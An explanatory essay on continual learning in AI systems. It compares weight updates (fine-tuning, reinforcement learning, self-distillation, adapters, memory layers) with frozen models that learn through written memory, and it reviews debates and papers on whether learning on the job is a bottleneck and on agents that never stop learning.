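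How much a model forgets while learning a new task may depend on where its training examples come from. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers itself, a reward marks them as good or bad, and training makes the good ones more likely. Reinforcement learning is "on-policy" when these answers come from the current model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared the two methods on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use with a language model of 3 billion weights, and on picking up a can with a simulated robot. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning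 could reach similar scores on the new task, but with much more forgetting.

They measured change in outputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)], summed over possible outputs y

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions p and q is zero when they are the same and grows as they diverge. Suppose a question has two correct answers and one wrong one, and the model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and the wrong one 0.6. Reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers equally raises their probabilities in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25, so KL(new‖old) is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If a human annotator instead always writes the less likely correct answer, supervised fine-tuning raises that answer's probability to 1. The model is again always right, but it has changed much more, with a KL of ln 10, or about 2.30.

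Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect solution with the smallest KL(new‖old). In their experiments, KL(old‖new) predicted forgetting best, with an R² of 0.96, so the proof and the main finding don't quite match, although KL(new‖old) also reached 0.93. The fit was weaker in the language models, at 0.71. The most convincing evidence comes from the digit task, for which they calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that forgetting depends on how far the outputs move, not on the training algorithm. Nobody yet knows why a larger shift on the new task damages unrelated abilities.

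In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same difference in Llama and Qwen language models of up to 8 billion weights. They also found that training on answers the model had produced before fine-tuning was not enough, but training on fresh answers generated at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting. This takes less computation than generating new answers at every step.

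Their explanation depends on the model having separate places for old and new knowledge. They simulated the old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves. When the model could form only one curve, imitation lost slightly less of its overlap with the old curve than reinforcement learning did (0.64 against 0.70). When the model had two curves, imitation lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning lost almost nothing, because reinforcement learning could shift one curve towards the new task and leave the other in place. A language model is arguably more like the model with two curves.

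On-policy training doesn't eliminate forgetting over a long series of tasks. *Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained with two standard reinforcement-learning methods still forgot earlier tasks, and that adding replay improved retention considerably. In *HINT-WAM*, which trains a robot model on its own attempts, success on the old tasks without replay was 44.05%, compared with 37.45% for supervised fine-tuning, but this was still less than half the model's earlier success rate.

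Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, and for many jobs there are only examples of good work. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* presents a method that uses such examples to train a model on its own answers. The same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher receives a question together with an expert's answer, while the student receives only the question. The student writes a response, and training adjusts its weights so that the probabilities it assigns to each next token move closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher gradually improves too.

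Using a model as its own teacher can work only if reading an expert's answer improves the model without changing it much. On a test of tool use, the model solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% as the teacher, when it saw an expert's answer to each problem. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning. The 100% doesn't show that stored examples would help as much with new requests, because those wouldn't come with an expert's answer.

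In the experiment with the 2025 disasters, the researchers asked direct questions about the articles and indirect ones, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year. "Strict" means that an answer was correct in every detail.

| Method | Direct questions, strict (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 |
| Further training on the articles themselves | 9 | 7 |
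| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Frozen model that always receives the right article | 91 | 100 |

Self-distillation put the facts into the weights in a form the model could use for other questions, though a frozen model with perfect lookup did slightly better. In another experiment, a model was trained on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. It kept its earlier skills with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning its performance on each task fell once it started the next.

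The method takes about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and roughly four times as long. It depends on the model's ability to learn from an example it reads, so it did worse than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion weights but was 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. The student also picked up odd habits, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Shenfeld and colleagues report that some loss of earlier abilities remains, and they leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work. A deployed system rarely has an expert's answer to each question, but *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a variant in which the teacher instead reads feedback such as error messages, which a coding tool could collect without human help.

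### Separate parameters for new material

Another way to limit the damage is to freeze the original weights and put new learning in added ones. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, does this with a small trainable correction. For a d × d matrix of weights W, the network uses W + BA, where B is d × r and A is r × d. Training changes only B and A. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million in W.

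Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. While the adapter is in place, however, it can affect every input, so training even a small one can still cause forgetting. Developers can train a separate adapter for each task, but then the system has to work out which one to use. The computing platform described earlier updates a single adapter in stages and can replay a few examples from each earlier stage.

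Memory layers allow much narrower changes. A memory layer holds many slots, often millions, and each token reads only a few of them. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), from Meta, updates only the slots that are read often for the new material and were rarely read for the original training data. A later paper, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), calls the scoring rule TF-IDF, after a formula from text search. The rule multiplies a slot's share of the reads in the new material by the logarithm of how rare the slot is elsewhere. Suppose one slot accounts for 5% of the reads in a new batch but also appears in 900 of 1,000 older batches. Its score is 0.05 × ln(1,000/900), or about 0.005. A slot with only 1% of the reads that appears in 5 of the older batches scores 0.01 × ln(1,000/5), or about 0.053. The program updates the second slot but not the first, because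 many other texts depend on the first.

The main experiment taught a model new facts and then tested it on questions about older ones. For the same amount of new learning, its score on the older questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with an adapter, and 11% with sparse memory updates. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* added memory layers to models that had been trained without them. These models also learned quickly and forgot little, while full fine-tuning taught them less and severely damaged their mathematical reasoning. Both papers test mostly factual questions, where the new material can fit into a few memory slots, and a new skill may be harder to confine in this way.

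Some recent models already contain a suitable place to write, a table whose rows they look up by the last few tokens of the text. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compared updating this table with training one adapter throughout, and with training a new adapter for each task and merging it into the weights. A follow-up, *Delta N-gram* (2026), summarises the results. With the table, a measure of how far the model's internal patterns had moved was 26% for mathematics and 15% for code, compared with 64% to 97% for mathematics and 35% to 39% for code with the adapters. With the table, the drift also didn't grow with the number of tasks, which is important for a system that never stops updating. But drift is an imperfect guide to lost ability. In the digit experiment in *RL's Razor*, similar measures accounted for only about half the variation in forgetting.

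### Networks that learn at several speeds

The methods described so far collect data first and then update the weights in a separate step. In test-time training, the network changes some of its weights, called fast weights, as it processes text. For each token, a layer computes a key k and a value v, then takes a gradient step that trains its fast weights to output v when given k. This requires no human labels, because k and v both come from the text, but it adds computation during use.

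Google's Titans design, first described around the start of 2025, adds a kind of momentum and a controlled form of forgetting. If M is the set of fast weights and ℓ is the squared error between the value it returns and v, each step computes

S_new = η × S_old − θ × (gradient of ℓ)

M_new = (1 − α) × M_old + S_new

The gradient is large when the text differs from what the memory would have returned, which the designers call surprise. The number θ sets how strongly a surprise changes the memory, η carries part of the surprise over to the tokens that follow, and α makes old content fade. Ordinary training fixes how the layer computes these numbers. The fast weights usually reset to the same values for each new text, so the network learns within a document but keeps nothing for the next one.

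*Nested Learning* (2025), also from Google, generalises the idea by describing a neural network as a set of connected optimisation problems, each of which compresses its input into a form of memory. In an ordinary language model, attention responds to every new token, but the weights stop changing after training. The paper proposes filling the gap between these extremes with blocks that update at different intervals, so that fast blocks can follow the current text and slow ones can retain lasting information. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to robotics, with a fast-learning part on top of a frozen part that was learned slowly. It tested growth on five physical robots but measured retention only in simulation, and only within families of skills the robots already had.

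A model that learns at several speeds can hold new information before it changes the slow weights, but it still needs a way to select which information should change them. Surprise is a risky guide because a false claim is often more surprising than a true one. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* advises against ever using surprise alone to select what a model learns, and recommends checking claims against evidence first.

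Fast writing can also overwrite earlier content when keys overlap, just as training on task B disturbed task A. *Delta N-gram* avoids most of this with the lookup table described above. Each short sequence of tokens maps to particular rows, so changing one row doesn't affect the others. Different texts can still interfere if they map to the same row. The earlier version of this method needed labels and a full backward pass through the network for every write. The new version writes during the forward pass, which the model already runs to produce an output.

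### Who makes the updates

Developers already update many deployed models using data from their users. Large recommender systems train on a stream of clicks and views. In 2022, ByteDance described one such system, Monolith, which updates the live model's parameters at short intervals. Cursor, which makes a code editor, said in 2025 that it was retraining its edit-suggestion model on whether users accepted the suggestions, and releasing new versions more than once a day.

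Such systems are continual learners in different senses. When engineers choose the data, train a new version, test it and then release it, the office receives a series of frozen models, each with its own test results. When the system changes its own weights during use, the version that handles the next message may be one that nobody has examined. Automated retraining lies between these. *Continual Learning in Practice* (Diethe, Borchert and colleagues, 2019), a proposal from Amazon, describes software that would monitor deployed models and retrain them when necessary, so that nobody would have to maintain them by hand. Engineers would no longer carry out each update, but new versions could still be tested before release.

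*On-Edge Acoustic Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a device that monitors machinery for sounds of wear and learns in two ways. A small model on the device adapts to the sounds it receives and adjusts its alarm threshold, while a separate pipeline sends data to the cloud for retraining. The local model can adjust to one particular machine without waiting for a new release, but it could also learn to treat a slowly worsening fault as normal.

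In maintenance work, people take a more direct part in the updates. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026) describes a system that recommends repairs and leaves the decision to an engineer. The system fine-tunes on the engineer's corrections and periodically retrains from scratch. It uses decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests, so people can read the model even though it keeps changing. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) adds an online-learning stage to a network that predicts how long repairs will take, because the products in use and the repair methods change over time.

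An updated model isn't necessarily better than the one it replaces. *ContinualDrive* (2026) updated driving planners, the parts of self-driving systems that choose a path, on real driving logs, one type of situation at a time. It then tested them in closed-loop simulation, where the planner's choices affect what happens next. In the main experiments, no update method measurably improved on the planner already in use. In a test more than ten times larger, every final version it evaluated did worse than the original planner. Training on all the situations together recovered much of the loss but still didn't beat the original.

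Backward transfer showed no detectable change in those runs because it doesn't compare the updated planner with the one people were using before. If a planner scores 0.90 on some type of situation when deployed, 0.85 just after an update meant to help with it, and 0.85 at the end, its backward transfer is zero, even though its users have a worse planner than they started with.

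## The case for frozen weights with a written memory, and how the two compare

A developer who freezes the weights doesn't have to worry that an update will quietly make the model worse. The system can still learn on the job if it records what happens and reads the records later, as a new employee learns from a handbook and old emails. Advocates of this approach think a deployed system can learn most of what it needs by reading.

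### How a frozen model learns by reading

If the office puts ten old messages and their correct departments in front of a new message, a frozen language model will usually sort the new one better. This is called in-context learning, and it works because the model computes its activations from the whole text, including the examples. OpenAI first demonstrated the ability with GPT-3 in 2020, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. That year, researchers at Meta introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the model's input. The store can hold much more text than the model can read at once.

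An agent can also write the text it later reads. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) lists several methods for this. In Reflexion, an agent writes down why it failed and reads the note before trying again. TextGrad revises a prompt using written criticism in place of a gradient. GEPA produces variants of a prompt and keeps the ones that score best. The same paper argues that such methods build text for a single interaction, so knowledge doesn't accumulate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) introduced ACE, which keeps a lasting playbook and edits it a few entries at a time.

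### One cycle, from mistake to better answer

Suppose the office uses a frozen language model with an ACE playbook to do its sorting. The entries below are invented, but they follow the format in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington and colleagues, 2026). Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped and how often it did harm.

1. The model reads "The link to my invoice is broken" and sends the message to repairs.
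2. A clerk moves it to billing.
3. A language model in the role of reflector compares the two decisions and works out what went wrong. Another, the curator, adds an entry to the playbook:

> [mistakes-00012] helpful=0 harmful=0 :: "Broken" may refer to a link or a web page. Send messages about invoices to billing, even if they contain "broken".

4. A week later, a customer writes, "I can't pay because the invoice page is broken." The program retrieves the entry, because it resembles the message, and puts it in the model's input.
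5. The model sends the message to billing, the clerk leaves it there, and the reflector raises the first count to 1.

Then the office starts selling watches, and a customer writes, "A link in my strap is broken, and I've lost the invoice." The same entry now makes the model send this message to billing when it should go to repairs. The reflector marks the entry as harmful, and the curator or a clerk can limit it to web links. The playbook contains both the lesson and its revision, whereas the learned sorter's correction for the kettle message left no such record of its side effect.

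ACE puts the whole playbook in the prompt, so the retrieval in step 4 is an addition that long playbooks need. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also revises the instructions for how an agent should build its context. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens (a few pages to a short novel), and the method reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts.

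A memory can also act on a frozen model without passing through its input. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, store past attempts, retrieve similar ones, and estimate from them how much better or worse than average each possible action turned out. This estimate is the action's advantage, A. The system adds a multiple of A to the model's score for the action, which changes its probability as follows:

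p_new(action) ∝ p_old(action) × exp(A/β)

The number β controls how far the memory can move the model from its usual behaviour. Suppose the frozen model gives repairs a probability of 0.6 and billing 0.4, and the advantages estimated from similar past messages are −0.5 for repairs and +0.5 for billing. With β = 0.5, the probability of billing rises to 0.83. Li and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best trade-off between expected advantage and KL divergence from the frozen model, so the memory reaches in one step the result that reinforcement learning would approach through many weight updates. People can still inspect the stored attempts, but the memory contains no written instructions for the model.

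### Robots that store skills separately

The robots in *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* store new experience in "competence capsules" outside their frozen networks. Each capsule holds a movement, the positions of the objects it involved, and a key for recognising similar situations. To grasp a cup that has been moved, the robot retrieves a capsule for grasping cups and shifts the stored movement to match the cup's new position.

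The robot writes a new capsule only if the frozen network's confidence has dropped, the situation lies near the edge of what an existing capsule covers, and the sensors confirm that the movement succeeded. The write takes a single step and doesn't change the weights or any existing capsule. The system can still forget despite its frozen weights, because unused capsules fade until the program removes them. The program also merges near-duplicates to keep the memory within a fixed size.

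On varied versions of familiar tasks, this growth raised success from 74.0% to 87.9%. In a simulated series of environments, backward transfer was −0.5 percentage points, compared with −11.4 for a low-rank adapter. Six of the ten authors work at Skylark Labs, which built the system and collected the physical-robot data, so an independent replication would be valuable. The paper doesn't report how often the success checks are wrong, and a failed grasp that passed the check would become a stored skill.

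When several capsules match, the robot blends their corrections:

correction = Σ wᵢqᵢvᵢ / max(1, Σ wᵢqᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the correction in capsule i, wᵢ is larger when the capsule's situation is closer to the current one, and qᵢ is the system's confidence in the capsule. If one capsule stores a correction of 4 cm with wq = 0.9, and another stores one of 1 cm with wq = 0.6, the robot shifts by (3.6 + 0.6)/1.5 = 2.8 cm, a number that neither capsule contains. Deleting the second capsule would change the shift to 3.6 cm, because the denominator can't fall below 1.

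### What people can learn from the entries

People can read a written memory directly. They can see when the system added an entry, correct a mistake in it, or delete it without touching the others. A developer who goes back to an old copy of the weights to undo an error also loses everything else the system has learned since. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists the lack of a reliable way to undo errors among the weaknesses of repeated fine-tuning.

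With frozen weights, an investigator can also delete one memory entry, run the same message again, and see whether the model chooses a different department. If the model's choices involve no randomness, any difference must come from the deletion.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is "loss of certification", more than computing time. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests, all for one particular set of weights. This is a strong reason to freeze the weights, but a weaker reason to trust the whole system, because nobody has tested those weights with the notes that the agent will write next month.

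A readable entry may also have had nothing to do with the behaviour. In the office's cycle, the model might have sent the second message to billing without the entry, and the reflector would still have counted the entry as helpful. *AdaMEM* (2026) shows that this confusion can hurt performance. It fine-tuned a model to write strategies for an agent. On a simulated shopping task, the agent scored 73.9 without this training and 54.5 when the training used strategies from every successful attempt. Training only on strategies that had changed the agent's action worked consistently better than either. Evidently, many of the strategies used in successful attempts had not contributed to the success.

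The deletion test can detect this for one entry at a time, but entries also interact. If two entries contain the same lesson, deleting either one alone changes nothing, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that neither matters. A memory with 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs to test, and larger groups can interact too. Retrieval narrows the search to the entries the model received for a given message, but the investigator then has to explain why the program selected those entries.

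More fundamentally, people can read the notes, but the notes only partly explain what the system does. The frozen network still has to turn them into actions, and how it does so is as hard to explain as any other behaviour of a large network. It may ignore a relevant note or apply it in the wrong place. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that when Claude struggled to get through a Pokémon game, the main limitation seemed to be its ability to use its memory system.

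### Is missing continual learning a bottleneck?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the best-known argument that reading is not enough in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). He had spent over 100 hours trying to get language models to help produce his show, and found no way to make them improve as his human editors did. He compares prompting to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from the teacher's written instructions. Patel argues that no student would learn to play this way, however much the teacher wrote.

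The comparison works best for skills that the model lacks. A model that already edits competently is more like a professional saxophonist who reads a bandleader's notes before a concert, and such notes can help a lot. But a written memory preserves only what a person or program selected to write down. Patel gives an example from his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which would often reverse an optimisation they had worked out together because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it.

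Patel gave even odds that an AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Ryan Greenblatt replied that reinforcement learning could resemble how people learn at work, by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. He thought current systems were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but considered these differences of degree. He added that for many useful tasks, something other than how well AI learned on the job was holding it back.

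Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel. In November 2025, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, where a system stores its lessons matters less than it appears, because a system that draws too little from each experience will learn slowly with either method.

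Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more optimistic. He said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it looked. In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview in February 2026, he described in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived version of how people learn on the job. He noted that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He thought in-context learning and broad training together might be enough for nearly everything he expected from AI. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning itself within a year or two.

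Patel answered that programming is a special case, because a codebase is already an external memory and few other jobs have one. Amodei agreed that a codebase serves as memory, but argued that if a model can read it and then do what takes a new employee six months to learn, reading has replaced learning on the job. Their disagreement depends on how much of an ordinary job is, or could be, written down. Patel also objected that models use very long texts less well. Amodei attributed this to training on shorter texts than the models later had to handle, which he considered an engineering problem.

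Two commentators doubted that the question mattered so much. The researcher Nathan Lambert called continual learning a distraction for algorithm designers and expected larger systems to eventually appear to learn like people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought models could transform the world without continual learning.

Sholto Douglas, another Anthropic researcher, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. With under three months of the year left, the published research doesn't support him. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, from October, states that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments, even though its own proposal relies on memory. In December 2025, Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, and that human-level continual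 learning might take another 5 to 10 years. The research so far is consistent with the second part. The first part depends largely on what companies call their products, so its outcome would be poor evidence either way. Amodei's prediction runs until early 2028.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

Harrington and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They gave every method the same language model (Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights), the same sequence of stages, and the same computing budget per stage. After each stage, they tested the model on all the stages.

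| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA | The prompt, keeping the variants that score best |
| ACE | A playbook in the prompt |
| SFT (supervised fine-tuning) | All the weights, to match correct answers |
| SDFT (self-distillation) | All the weights, with the model from the previous stage as teacher |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | All the weights, to make rewarded answers more likely |
| SDPO (preference learning) | All the weights, to favour the model's better answers over its worse ones |
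| Cartridges | A small trained component that stands in for a long text, next to a frozen model |
| In-place TTT (test-time training) | Some weights, for one input at a time |

In the first experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage, and ACE showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Only SDFT finished at or above the original model in all three subjects. Cartridges and in-place TTT mostly stayed flat or declined.

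This is good evidence against carrying a single prompt from job to job, but weaker evidence against written memory in general, because an office could save the finance prompt and reload it for finance questions with no loss. The scoring may also have exaggerated the forgetting. Each subject required a different answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero, so a prompt full of biology instructions could cause a finance answer to score zero without any loss of financial skill.

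The second experiment used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, with unchanged facts as a control. GEPA had the highest scores on changed facts, 0.18 in the first period and 0.24 in the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did best among the methods that update weights. On changed facts, it averaged 1.6 points above the original model, and its largest gain was 6.2 points. Each test set had 50 questions, so even the largest gain amounts to about three questions.

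An appendix weakens this result. Many of the Wikipedia edits changed only format or wording, so Harrington and colleagues filtered them out and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. SDFT no longer damaged the unchanged facts, but neither it nor SFT learned the new ones. SDPO's score rose to 0.22 by the last period, from the original model's 0.17, and GRPO scored about the same without damaging the unchanged facts. The conflict between learning new facts and keeping old ones had mostly come from the noisy data. None of the eight methods looked up the current article, which is what most people would do with a fact that changes every month. In the experiment on the 2025 disasters, perfect lookup had slightly outperformed self-distillation.

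In the test of slow change, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The original model was right about half the time. SDFT stayed near 50% on past years but rose to about 62% on future ones, while Cartridges scored 55% to 58% on both. ACE did better on past years but failed on future ones. GEPA added general advice about financial analysis that didn't help, and GRPO got worse, probably because a share price is a very noisy reward. The 62% is uncertain because the series ends in 2020, so the last test on a future year can cover only that year's 50 reports. Random guessing would get at least 31 of 50 (62%) right about 6% of the time.

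In the fourth experiment, the agent's own actions changed its environment. It had to complete chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email, and a chain counted only if every step succeeded. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. SFT raised the 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40.0% on three-step chains and 20.0% on five-step chains, but to only 6.7% on ten-step chains. We can't rank the two methods from these results, because the models and the experience both differed. The playbook was built from 25 to 30 chains, while SFT used 1,360 successful attempts for three-step chains alone, most of them from a stronger model. Both methods did turn experience into better performance on a task where mistakes accumulate.

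Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is not enough in most of these settings and that different kinds of change need different updates. Their conclusion about prompting holds for the two methods they tested, on a small model that answered without first reasoning at length. The evidence for weight updates is strongest where one model must gather skill across several subjects and weakest for changing facts, where the gains were small and they did not test the obvious alternative.

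### What each approach costs

Other work from 2026 compares costs, though seldom on equal terms. Li and colleagues report that their experience memory outperformed WebRL, a fine-tuning method for web agents, at less than a thirtieth of the cost. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) measured 12 configurations over a three-stage series. The cheapest, its own default method, took 6.8 hours on a graphics processor and cost $13.60. But these figures leave out the charge for text that commercial models read, which is the main running cost of a written memory.

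This charge recurs with every request. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens read, a full playbook of 50,000 tokens, the limit in the Gmail experiment, adds 5 cents to each request, while ten retrieved entries of 50 tokens each add a twentieth of a cent. If a weight update that teaches the same lessons costs $100, it becomes cheaper than the full playbook after 2,000 requests, but cheaper than retrieval only after 200,000.

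*Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) found such savings when it compared ACE with GraphMemory, a system that retrieves only part of its memory, on two financial tasks. GraphMemory used 79% to 92% fewer tokens in testing at similar accuracy, and in one case it reduced the estimated cost of building the memory from $392.40 to $68.40. In another case, ACE's playbook grew until the model no longer fitted in the graphics processor's 48 gigabytes of memory.

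A weight update is also worthwhile only if the model can use what it learns. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models on twenty facts, one after another. The models could easily recite a new fact but had more trouble using it to answer other questions. Varied training examples helped more than repetition, but someone has to produce them for every fact, whereas a written memory needs only one note per fact.

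### A task that could decide between them

To settle the dispute, we would need to test both approaches on a job in which the employer can recognise good work but struggles to describe it, and in which experience builds up beyond what the model can read at once. Programming can't settle it, because so much of what a programmer needs is already in the code. Tasks that depend on changing facts can't either, since both sides accept that a system can look those facts up.

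Patel's editing work could be used to compare the two approaches. Two copies of the same model could edit his programmes for six months and receive the same corrections. One would stay frozen but keep every draft and correction on file, and could write and retrieve notes freely. The other would train on the same material. Both would have the same total budget, including the cost of reading, and Patel would judge new episodes without knowing which copy had edited them. If the frozen copy stopped improving after a few weeks while the other continued, the skill it lacked would be one that notes can't convey. If the two kept performing equally well, the case for changing the weights would depend only on price.

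A third copy could test the compromise in *Position* (2026), which argues for learning through memory day to day and updating the weights only occasionally. This copy would keep notes like the frozen copy and train on them once a month. If it beat the other two, developers would have to decide which notes to train into the weights and how often to replace a model they have already tested.

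## The case for agents that never stop learning

Even a model trained on its notes once a month has separate periods of learning and use. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, and other researchers, many at the University of Alberta, want to end that separation. They argue that an agent in a complicated world can never store everything it might need to know, so it should keep learning for as long as it acts, however much it learned beforehand.

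### A world too big to learn once

Khurram Javed and Sutton named this idea the big world hypothesis in 2024. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) point out that an agent much smaller than its world perceives it as always changing. Suppose the office's message sorter has room for 20 rules, one per product, but the office sells 40 products, 20 in summer and 20 in winter. Although every year is the same, a sorter that swaps its rules each spring and autumn will do better than one with any fixed set of 20.

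An even simpler case is a signal that is +1 for 50 steps, then −1 for 50, and so on forever. An agent has to guess each value before it arrives, and it can store only one number, its current guess. If the guess never changes, the best choice is 0, which is wrong by 1 every time, so the mean squared error is 1. If the agent instead always guesses the last value it saw, it is wrong by 2 once every 50 steps, so the mean squared error is 4/50 = 0.08.

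The agent could also move its guess only part of the way towards each new value:

new guess = old guess + α × (value − old guess)

The step size α determines how quickly it learns, and therefore how well it does in the long run:

| How the agent learns | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| It stops learning while its guess is +1 | 2 |
| It learns more and more slowly (α = 1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) | Approaches 1 |
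| It keeps learning slowly (α = 0.1) | 0.42 |
| It repeats the last value (α = 1) | 0.08 |

The agent in the second row averages everything it has seen, which would work well if the signal had one true value plus noise. Here the average tends to 0, and more data only increases the agent's confidence in a poor guess.

An agent that could also count the steps since the last switch would predict the signal perfectly and have nothing left to learn. So the need to keep learning comes from the agent's size relative to its world, and even a completely regular world can be too big for a small agent.

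### Problems whose best agents never settle

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a reinforcement-learning problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning.

"A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning" makes "never stop" precise. It treats an agent as any rule that takes the whole history of actions and observations and gives probabilities for the next action. The designer chooses a set of basic behaviours, called the basis, such as those produced by every possible setting of the weights in a particular network. After each new experience, a learning rule picks one member of the basis, as gradient descent picks new weights. An agent reaches the basis if, after some possible history, it behaves like one fixed member forever. A continual learning agent never reaches the basis, and a problem is continual when all the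 best available agents are continual learning agents.

In the signal example, the basis could be the set of constant guesses. The agent that repeats the last value keeps switching between +1 and −1, so it never settles on one guess in the basis, and it performs better than every agent that does.

Abel and colleagues also ran a small experiment with ten versions of a grid world, which differed in their walls and rewards. At every step, the world had a 0.001 chance of switching to another version, and the agent could not directly tell which version it was in. They compared two agents that used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. One agent kept a constant step size of 0.1, while the other reduced its step size to zero over time and so stopped learning. Averaged over 250 runs, the agent that kept learning earned more reward. Abel and colleagues call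 this result unsurprising, and it mainly illustrates the definition.

Under this definition, whether an agent ever stops learning depends on the choice of basis. "Repeat the last value" is a fixed rule, so if the designer adds it to the basis, the same agent counts as settled from its first step, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Abel and colleagues prove that almost any continual problem stops being continual under some other choice of basis. They argue that any definition of learning will need an arbitrary reference point of this sort, and that in practice the available computing power and the network's design narrow the choice.

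That reply works well for a network trained by gradient descent, where the basis is obviously the set of possible weights. It doesn't settle whether a frozen language model that keeps notes is learning. Judged by its weights, the model never learns, but if the basis contains the behaviours it would show with each possible fixed set of notes, it may never stop learning. So even a proof that the best agents never stop learning would not show that their weights have to change.

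A second 2026 paper titled *Position*, about deployed reinforcement learning, uses the definition to criticise current practice. It argues that developers who train an agent, freeze it and later replace it are treating deployment as a series of separate problems, each of which ends. It favours an agent that keeps searching, such as one that adjusts its own step size by a method Sutton published in 1992. The step size never shrinks to zero, so the agent never settles. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which kind of agent a developer has released, since Abel and colleagues prove that no general procedure can determine whether a given agent will ever settle.

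### Putting the agent inside its world

Researchers also need test problems that are too big for the agent. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) complain that existing benchmarks change in unnatural ways and don't reflect the situation of a small agent, which has to take in, keep and discard the right information. They propose that in a better simulation, the agent's capacity must limit its performance, and the agent must do worse if it stops learning.

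Formal versions of the hypothesis often limit the agent, for example by capping how much information it can hold. But such a cap is somewhat arbitrary, and a bigger computer might lift it. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by making the agent part of its environment. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any program, including one that learns. The program takes up a finite number of cells in an infinite grid, so it stays smaller than its world however much it grows.

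They then define a goal for such an agent, called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

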